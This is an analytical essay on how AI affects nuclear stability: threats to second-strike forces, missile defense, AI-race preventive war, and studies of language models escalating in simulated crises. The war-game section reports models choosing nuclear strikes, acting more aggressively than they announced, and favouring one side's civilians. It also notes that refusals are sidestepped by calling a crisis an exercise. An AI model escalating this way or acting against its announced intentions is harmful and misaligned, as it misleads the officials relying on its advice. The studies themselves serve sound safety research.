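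A government may be vulnerable to a disarming first strike without knowing it, or may fear one that its rival could not carry out. Real vulnerability gives the rival an opportunity, but fear alone is enough to make a government build more weapons or prepare to launch them sooner. AI makes it harder for a government to know whether it is vulnerable. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and deterrence with Nikita Lalwani in Foreign Affairs in 2025, later told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that a state could get much better at analyzing the data it already collects without its rivals noticing. Those rivals might therefore miss a real breakthrough or believe in one that had not happened.

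### The argument

The case that AI endangers the second strike has five premises:

1. AI can combine data from many sensors well enough to track all of a rival's submarines and mobile launchers at once.
2. The attacker's weapons can destroy what its sensors track before the rival launches.
3. Missile defense can stop whatever survives.
4. Leaders on at least one side believe all this.
5. Someone therefore strikes first or puts nuclear forces on higher alert.

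The worry is older than modern AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) summarizes their reasoning that arsenals are less likely to survive an attack because weapons have become more accurate and forces harder to hide. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) draws on their work to argue that very accurate weapons could destroy silos with small warheads and little fallout, killing perhaps tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

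Accuracy is enough to threaten silos, because they don't move. Against submarines and mobile launchers, it is useless without a current location.

### The survival arithmetic

If an attacker destroys each weapon with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n weapons is pⁿ. The table applies this to a force of 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers.

| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 submarines lost | All 100 launchers lost | Everything lost |
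|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of about 100 launchers would still have a nearly two-in-three chance of missing at least one. Missing a submarine would be worse for the attacker than missing a single launcher, because one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

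Small forces are much easier to destroy completely. Britain relies entirely on submarines and usually has one on patrol, so an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each submarine on patrol would usually have the same chance of destroying the whole British force, if it could also destroy the submarines in port. It would still have to consider how the United States, Britain's ally, might respond. The rest of the argument is mostly about the United States, Russia and China.

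The outcomes for different submarines are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that one sensor network either finds all 10 submarines or misses them all, that it works 95% of the time, and that the weapons never fail. Each submarine still has a 95% chance of being lost, but the chance of losing all 10 is 95%, compared with 60% if the outcomes were independent. The other 5% of the time, all 10 survive, which is far worse for the attacker than missing one or two.

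A shared countermeasure can push the estimate the other way. Suppose the attacker calculates a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, and so a 90% chance of destroying all 10. Unknown to the attacker, there is a 20% chance that the defender has a jamming device that cuts the chance of destroying each submarine to 50%. The true chance of destroying all 10 is then 72%. An analyst who knew about the device but treated the submarines as independent would underestimate this. The average chance per submarine is 89%, which would give only a 32% chance of destroying all 10.

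### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all radar and light, so navies detect submarines mostly by listening for them. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals that mean little separately. According to Winter-Levy, these include sonar, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar might detect. Pimpale proposes large groups of radar satellites, along with satellites that measure depth with pulses of light. The light could reveal even a stationary submarine down to about 200 meters, which covers typical patrol depths, but only in clear weather. Both methods would give only temporary sightings, so the attacker would also need underwater drones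 to keep track of a submarine.

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University, concluded from first principles that new sensors might make it impossible to hide submarines. Tom Stefanick, in a paper that Winter-Levy recommends, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale's plan depends on drones that cannot operate for long or communicate covertly over long distances, and many would have to work in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A defender can also play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. The United States will not launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028, so continuous coverage of the oceans by radar satellite is still years away.

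The US Navy had a temporary advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviets were slow to adapt. The Americans never came close to a splendid first strike, but the episode shows that a government can spend years more vulnerable than it realizes.

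### Finding mobile launchers

Launchers on land are probably easier for AI to find. Armies parade them in public, so there are plenty of photographs for training recognition software. American satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine. As early as the 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans.

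The attacker has to know where a launcher will be when the weapon lands. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour could be up to 20 kilometers from its last known position after a half-hour missile flight, which leaves an area of about 1,260 square kilometers to search. After 10 minutes, the area is about 140 square kilometers. Roads and terrain would shrink both figures, but the area grows with the square of the time, so faster analysis and faster missiles help an attacker a great deal. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometers in 10 minutes.

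Faster launchers help the defender, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker must search. Defenders can also hide launchers in tunnels, hang netting over roads, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Moving at night or under cloud used to help, but radar satellites work in both conditions. Decoys seem likely to stay effective longer. An attacker that aims two warheads at each of 100 launchers needs 200 warheads. If the defender adds four convincing decoys per launcher, the attacker needs 1,000, almost two-thirds of the deployed warheads that New START allowed each side.

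*A Stable Nuclear Future?* identifies scale as the main hurdle, since the attacker has to track every launcher. Software that finds most of them could be very useful in a conventional war, but a first strike that relied on it could still be suicidal.

### Missile defense and Golden Dome

An attacker could accept a less thorough first strike if its missile defense could stop the missiles that survived. The defense would have less than half an hour to detect them, separate warheads from decoys, and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. If one submarine fired 200 warheads and the defense had a 99% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be 13%.

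The United States is pursuing a national missile defense program called Golden Dome. Pimpale expects it to revive Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan for interceptors in orbit that the government abandoned because of its cost. Winter-Levy says the system now under discussion might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralize it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender would lose a spending contest. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the defender.

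That example requires a hundredfold cut in cost. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut for the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Even that looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. Research and overheads account for roughly 50% to 70% of spending at two American rocket companies, so if AI reduced both to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that production also involves a lot of office work, and that some satellite parts sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Larger savings are therefore possible, but someone would still have to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors.

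Rivals would see the construction and could respond by adding cheap decoys, attacking the interceptors, or using weapons that missile defense cannot stop. One such weapon is Russia's undersea drone Poseidon, formerly called Status-6.

### Could countermeasures defeat superintelligence?

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states could protect their nuclear weapons even from a rival with superintelligence. Superintelligence could not predict a commander's routes if the commander chose them by flipping a coin in private, because it would lack the necessary information. A worried state could also add decoys or hide nuclear weapons on the seabed. As a last resort, it could smuggle them into the rival's territory, as Ukraine did with the drones it used against Russian airfields.

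Fearon's other objection is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work together the first time. If 5,000 steps each had a 99.99% chance of success, the chance that all would succeed would be only 61%. This overstates the difficulty, because a real plan would have backups. But the attacker couldn't test whether the backups were adequate either.

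The coin flip is the weaker part of this case, because it prevents an AI from predicting where a submarine will go but doesn't hide the submarine from sensors that can detect it. Smuggled bombs would restore deterrence at great risk, since the state that hid them would have less control over them and their discovery could itself start a war. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a second-strike capability may be dangerous as well as expensive.

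Edward Geist, who wrote the 2018 RAND paper with Lohn, makes a stronger claim in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist thinks combining the sensor data for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a useful time. Winter-Levy does not go that far. Proofs of this kind often concern the hardest cases of a problem and rest on unproved assumptions, and a good approximation might be enough for an attacker. Geist argues more convincingly that AI can design decoys and false signals as well as see through them, a point the machine learning researcher's group also made at RAND's workshops.

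An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by disabling the command network instead of the weapons. Winter-Levy thinks this might at least give the attacker time to find the launchers. But some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

Most of these defenses take time to put in place. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Fearon and Pimpale can't settle this from the properties of sensors and missiles alone, because it also depends on how soon governments notice the problem. New decoys might take months and new submarines many years. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within a few months, a defender might have deployed few of the good countermeasures it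 had planned. But the attacker would face delays too, since it would have to build weapons, change its plans and convince its leaders that the software was right.

### Would a leader take the risk?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a leader must stand to gain before a first strike is worthwhile. The strike breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

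which gives

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, V is the value of success, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of the strike itself. Leaving out I, V would have to be at least two-thirds of D to justify a strike with a 60% chance of success. At 90%, V would still have to be at least a ninth of D, which is enormous if D is the loss of most of the country's cities.

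The formula assumes that a leader who waits is safe. In a crisis, the leader may expect the rival to strike first. Suppose waiting leads to the same damage D with probability q. Striking then looks better whenever q is greater than 1 − π, even if the leader has nothing else to gain. A leader with a 90% chance of success would have a reason to strike if they believed the chance of being attacked was above 10%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear increases the other's. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely and thinks this mutual fear is the greater danger.

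The formula also treats anything short of complete success as total failure, whereas American policy has long placed value on partial success. Under an approach called damage limitation, the United States aims at an adversary's nuclear forces because losing two cities would be far better than losing 20. Most academic specialists reply that any realistic number of surviving weapons would still be devastating, and that trying to destroy a rival's forces makes the rival more nervous. If the damage limitation view prevails in a crisis, AI could lead to a first strike well before it makes a splendid one possible, because a president would only need to believe that the losses would be bearable.

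Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political restraint. The episode is modest evidence of such restraint, because the early American arsenal was small and nobody then feared a Soviet nuclear strike.

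### How states respond to the fear of a first strike

In the 2024 expert survey, Williams and colleagues asked how forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would change if missile submarines became more detectable by 2030. The median respondent would not change their forecast. Many others would, but there was no consensus on whether the risk would go up or down.

This is some evidence against the idea that every advance in submarine detection brings nuclear war closer. Experts might still think a disarming capability would raise the risk, because making submarines "more detectable" is much less than being able to find all of them at once. A median can also hide a minority who expect higher risk. If 60 of 100 respondents expected no change and 40 expected the risk to double, the median multiplier would be 1 but the average would be 1.4. The answers, like the survey's multipliers for wars,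 also aren't estimates of cause and effect. The same participants did associate larger arsenals with somewhat higher risk, and countries are likely to respond to better detection by enlarging their arsenals.

More weapons make a force harder to destroy. If a state doubles its mobile launchers from 100 to 200, a rival with a 99% chance of destroying each one sees its chance of destroying them all fall from 37% to 13%. The rival may then build more warheads and sensors to catch up, even if both governments want only to protect themselves.

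Other responses make accidents and mistakes more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving launchers faster, cutting back on communications that an enemy might intercept, and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. A state could also adopt launch on warning or, as *Out of the Loop Again* describes, automate its retaliation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) also writes that both technological progress and beliefs about it influence the risks countries will take when they bring AI into nuclear systems.

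In the illustrative false-alarm model, the risk of inadvertent war is 0.4% a year. If fear of being disarmed made leaders twice as likely to launch on a false alarm, that risk would rise to 0.8%, even if the rival could not find a single submarine. A higher alert level is cheaper and quicker to achieve than a new fleet, so a government that suddenly lost confidence in its second strike would probably raise alert levels first.

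## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from sanctions to air strikes, or from conventional to nuclear weapons. A leader who raises alert levels for fear of being disarmed is escalating, and leaders may increasingly take such steps after reading advice from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers have tested what these models might recommend by having them lead imaginary countries in war games. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there are no records of one to use in testing. Models can also play hundreds of games in the time human teams need for a few.

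### How a crisis game works

Researchers write a prompt that gives the model a role and describes its country's history, forces and aims. Each turn, the model reads an update and chooses from a menu of actions that may range from peace talks to nuclear attack. A program or a second language model works out the results and describes the new situation to all players.

Researchers usually measure escalation by giving each action a severity score. In one widely copied scheme, starting peace talks scores −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60. Averages of these scores can mislead, because 30 actions that average 2 points could be 30 minor provocations, or one nuclear attack and 29 harmless actions.

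### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each play all eight countries in a simulated two-week crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, escalated most severely. This suggests that such training makes models less likely to escalate, but it is only one comparison, and all five models are now several generations old.

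In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

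Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can control the problem. They replayed part of Rivera's game with a small model that had little safety training, and its average escalation score was 6.37. Reducing the randomness of its output to nearly zero lowered the score to 3.33. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting lowered the score to 2.76, and the number of nuclear actions in ten games fell from about six to none.

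Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well. If one added sentence can make a model more cautious, a different one can probably make it more aggressive, and an official who wanted a forceful response could add that one instead.

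### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six times, and each model also played itself once. The models led two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one stronger in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 actions ran from complete surrender, through tactical nuclear strikes on military targets, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Actions at the nuclear levels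 had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by up to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450, the score for a tactical nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis. The table excludes self-play games from the wins but includes them in the other columns.

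| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in most of its nuclear moves. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was restrained, and its opponents took advantage. It reached 450 in 17% of those games, but in every game with a deadline. Payne infers that its training had set a high threshold for nuclear use rather than an absolute prohibition, and that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another.

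The evidence that deadlines had an effect is suggestive but thin. If they made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would still split this unevenly in the same direction about 3% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different plots, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the model read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy was plotting to overthrow its government. The higher stakes could explain some of the change.

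The 95% figure may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale puts a threat to destroy cities (850) above an actual tactical strike (450), so a game could count as reaching tactical use without any weapon being fired. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those came from three separate games in which no one ever used one, the share with real nuclear use would still be about 81%.

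### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models single questions instead of having them play whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

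In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23% from GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%) but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9%), so describing a model only as cautious or aggressive can be misleading.

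The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42%.

Models' recommendations varied widely with the country they were advising. They recommended nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use. An informal test of newer models gives clearer evidence of a double standard. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 civilians on its own side but kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck 10 times out of 12 when playing the United States against China, but never when playing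 China against the United States in an identically worded scenario. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about 4. The rates for the other five models did not change significantly.

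### Why the results differ so much

Payne found that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, while Jensen and colleagues found that models nearly always avoided nuclear use. Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, as did a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models one decision in a fictional conflict where launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate.

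| Test of GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games (450 or higher) |
| Payne, deadline | 100% of games (450 or higher) |
| Jensen and colleagues | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | 100% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because each game gives the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one such choice. A model that rarely recommends nuclear use in a single answer could therefore still recommend it at some point in a long crisis.

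The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest of the models' behavior. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Combat wore down a player's forces, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. A model that refused to match its opponent was therefore likely to lose, which makes it less surprising that the models did not use the options to concede.

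*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of this explanation. The AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first set their own goals. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one gained new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves did more to make their results differ from Payne's.

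Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. There is much less writing about how to accept defeat. The two explanations are compatible, since a goal could bring out habits that a model learned from its training texts. League and Dawson's result is only partly reassuring, because real governments have goals and officials would tell an AI adviser what they are.

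### From the game to the world

A model may recommend a launch because it treats the crisis as fiction. Several models Touchent tested refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch but took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. Results from games may therefore overstate how often a model would recommend a launch in a real emergency. But the refusals are not a dependable safeguard, because an official could describe a real crisis as an exercise. Launch decisions can also depend on the language a model reasons in. In a scenario it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

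Fixed answer choices can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time proposing to cooperate if certain conditions were met. Without that option, some of these answers would have been counted as refusals to cooperate. The problem was smaller for escalation questions, where models chose "none of the above" in 12 of 64 answers.

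People also escalate in wargames. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recalls Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same scenarios as the models, so a high rate of nuclear use among models does not show that they are worse than human players. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would fight. This is a good reason not to use such games to forecast wars, but not a reason to avoid using them to test software.

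A final objection is that no one is proposing to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne agrees. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use; Israel and North Korea have not.

### Advice without authority

A model can influence a nuclear decision without the power to launch. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander might see only the resulting list. Suppose leaders adopt a model's recommendation one time in five and otherwise decide for themselves. Replacing a model that recommends nuclear options 8% of the time with one that recommends them 23% of the time would then raise the share of decisions in which leaders choose nuclear options by 3 percentage points. Automation bias would make the effect larger.

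Inconsistent advice could also let an official who already favored a nuclear threat keep asking until the model agreed, then present the answer as independent support. In five attempts at each escalation prompt, DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42% of the prompts.

Nobody can test an AI adviser in a real nuclear crisis, so games are among the few ways to find such faults beforehand. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that finding faults is the proper use of open-ended games today, and that doing well in one does not by itself show that a model is safe for planning or crisis response. The model may help determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. If it wrongly assumes that a threat will make the enemy back down, it can recommend the threat and then describe the enemy backing down.

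### When imagined wars seem likely

Language models can also write detailed forecasts of how a crisis might unfold, and these could make nuclear war seem more likely than it is. A vivid, coherent story is easy to remember and to mistake for evidence. If a model writes 1,000 scenarios and 200 of them end in nuclear war, the 20% is a share of those scenarios, not the probability of war. Leaders under pressure may confuse the two, especially if several models agree. That agreement may be weak evidence if the models were trained on the same text.

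The forecast could then help bring about the attack it predicts. A government that expects an attack puts its forces on alert, and its rival sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the forecast. Something similar happened in the early 1980s, when the Soviet program VRYAN reinforced fears of an American first strike.

There is little direct evidence that text written by a language model would have this effect on leaders, and imagining a war can also make people more careful. Proud Prophet, for example, shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. But that was a single exercise in peacetime, and people had time to reflect on it afterwards. Leaders who received a stream of new scenarios during a crisis would have much less time to reflect, and Slovic and Lin warn that the volume of information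 could itself overwhelm them.

### A more informative experiment

League and Dawson propose keeping the model and scenario fixed while varying whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they receive a goal or set their own. This would separate the explanations that their first test could not. They expect to need a few hundred games. With about 100 games in each of two versions, researchers could reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points in nuclear use. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 400 games in each.

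Repeating the experiment with the same model would not reveal a bias that affects every run, so the results also need an outside comparison. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. Past crises are a less reliable benchmark because a model may repeat what it has read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation on the board.

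The experiment closest to the real concern would have people make the decisions. Researchers could randomly assign teams of officials to face the same crisis with no AI adviser, an ordinary one, or one secretly adjusted to favor nuclear threats. If the teams with the adjusted adviser made more threats, the difference would measure how much a model's bias affects human decisions. Researchers could use the same design to test the effect of AI-generated forecasts, by asking teams how likely they think nuclear war is before and after reading the forecasts.

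## Whether a race for advanced AI could start a war

A government might be tempted to start a preventive war if it expected to lose the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the superintelligence that might follow it. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

A preventive attacker fears what its rival will be able to do later, while a preemptive attacker thinks its rival is about to strike. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in a collection from Perry World House, notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. Mueller also lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as possible means of preventive attack, so a government could start with something well short of war.

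### The commitment problem

Because war harms both sides, two governments that agree about who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. Robert Powell later showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

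A small model shows how this works. Two states compete for a prize, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning now, and a war costs it 0.1, so

war now = 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1

If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival has to offer only as much as the declining state could gain by fighting then. If its chance of winning has changed to p, that is p − 0.1, or nothing if p is below 0.1. So, at best,

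waiting = 1 + (p − 0.1) = 0.9 + p

The declining state prefers war now if p is below 0.2.

Both sides would do better with a deal. Suppose p will be 0.1 and war also costs the rising state 0.1. War now is worth 1.1 to the declining state and 0.7 to the rising one, but a deal to split the two prizes could give them 1.2 and 0.8. The rising state would then have to hand over 0.2 in the second period, when its rival could no longer gain anything by fighting. The declining state doesn't believe the rising state would do this, so it attacks, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength.

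Nuclear weapons might raise the declining state's losses from war to 1. War now would then be worth only 0.2, while waiting would be worth at least 1, so the motive to attack now disappears. In this model, any losses above 0.2 are enough to remove it. The motive could return if the declining state expected to escape retaliation, perhaps through a disarming strike. If its losses are 1 with retaliation and 0.1 without it, attacking can be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 11%.

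The motive could also return if the state feared something worse than losing the prize, such as the destruction of its government. Suppose this would add a loss of L, which the state would also suffer if it fought now and lost. If waiting made that loss certain, war would be the better choice whenever L exceeded about 1.3. But if waiting carried only a 40% chance of that loss, no value of L would make war the better choice, because fighting also carries a 40% chance of defeat.

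How long the shift in power lasts also matters. If the prize lasts five periods and the declining state's chance of winning falls permanently after the first, the cost of war must be at least 2, rather than 1, to rule out war. A gradual decline is much safer. A state whose chance falls from 0.6 to 0.24 all at once has a reason to attack, but it never has one if the chance falls by 0.09 a period.

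The most detailed study of this risk for AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025). It points to the same conditions but concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, puts the odds of attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

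### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

An AI race would create the situation in the model if four premises held:

1. Advanced AI would give one country a decisive advantage.
2. Its rivals would see this coming.
3. Their leaders would believe it.
4. An attack on data centers or chip plants would stop it at an acceptable cost.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt the first premise. They imagine AI improving in numbered steps. A country at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15, but perhaps not one at step 29. The advantage would depend on the size of the lead, and rivals can keep the lead small by stealing models. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival would still need enough chips and skilled people to use a stolen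 model.

The Manhattan Project suggests that such a secret would be hard to keep. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, uses Toby Ord's account of Soviet spying on the project to conclude that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even under wartime security.

Armed forces may also be slow to turn AI into military power. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for drone swarms is useless until someone builds the factories, settles thousands of small decisions and teaches an army to fight with them. Recent progress in software does little to shorten those steps. Cyber weapons are an exception, since they need no factory. If most of the military benefit arrived over years, the other side's decline would be closer to the model's gradual version than its sudden one.

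Nuclear weapons limit what a country could achieve even with a large lead in AI. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon argues that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Unless AI made a disarming strike possible, a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would risk its wealth and influence more than its survival.

The main reason to accept the first premise is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader might lose control of systems improving that quickly, in which case no country would have the advantage. But that risk would give a rival another reason to attack.

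### Would rivals notice, and believe it?

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will track American AI closely and that American security probably could not prevent this. But spies who can see inside an AI project can probably steal from it too, so the more China knew about an American breakthrough, the shorter the American lead would probably be. China would therefore be unlikely to know about a breakthrough and still be far behind. The greatest danger would come from a rival that knew about a breakthrough but could not copy it, for instance because it had too few chips.

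Leaders would also have to take the breakthrough seriously. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which could reduce the risk of preventive war. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, learn what it could through espionage, and then put the technology to better use, a plan that an attack would spoil.

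These attitudes could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to risk war if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, in which participants who thought AGI gave the first country to develop it a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive American response. Exercises are weak evidence of what a president would do, but these support the idea that belief in the technology makes leaders more willing to act. Clark sees a dilemma for advisers, because convincing leaders that AI is immensely powerful might also make them more likely to attack.

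### Would an attack work?

Data centers are easier to find than submarines. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An attacker could also target chip plants, power supplies or AI researchers.

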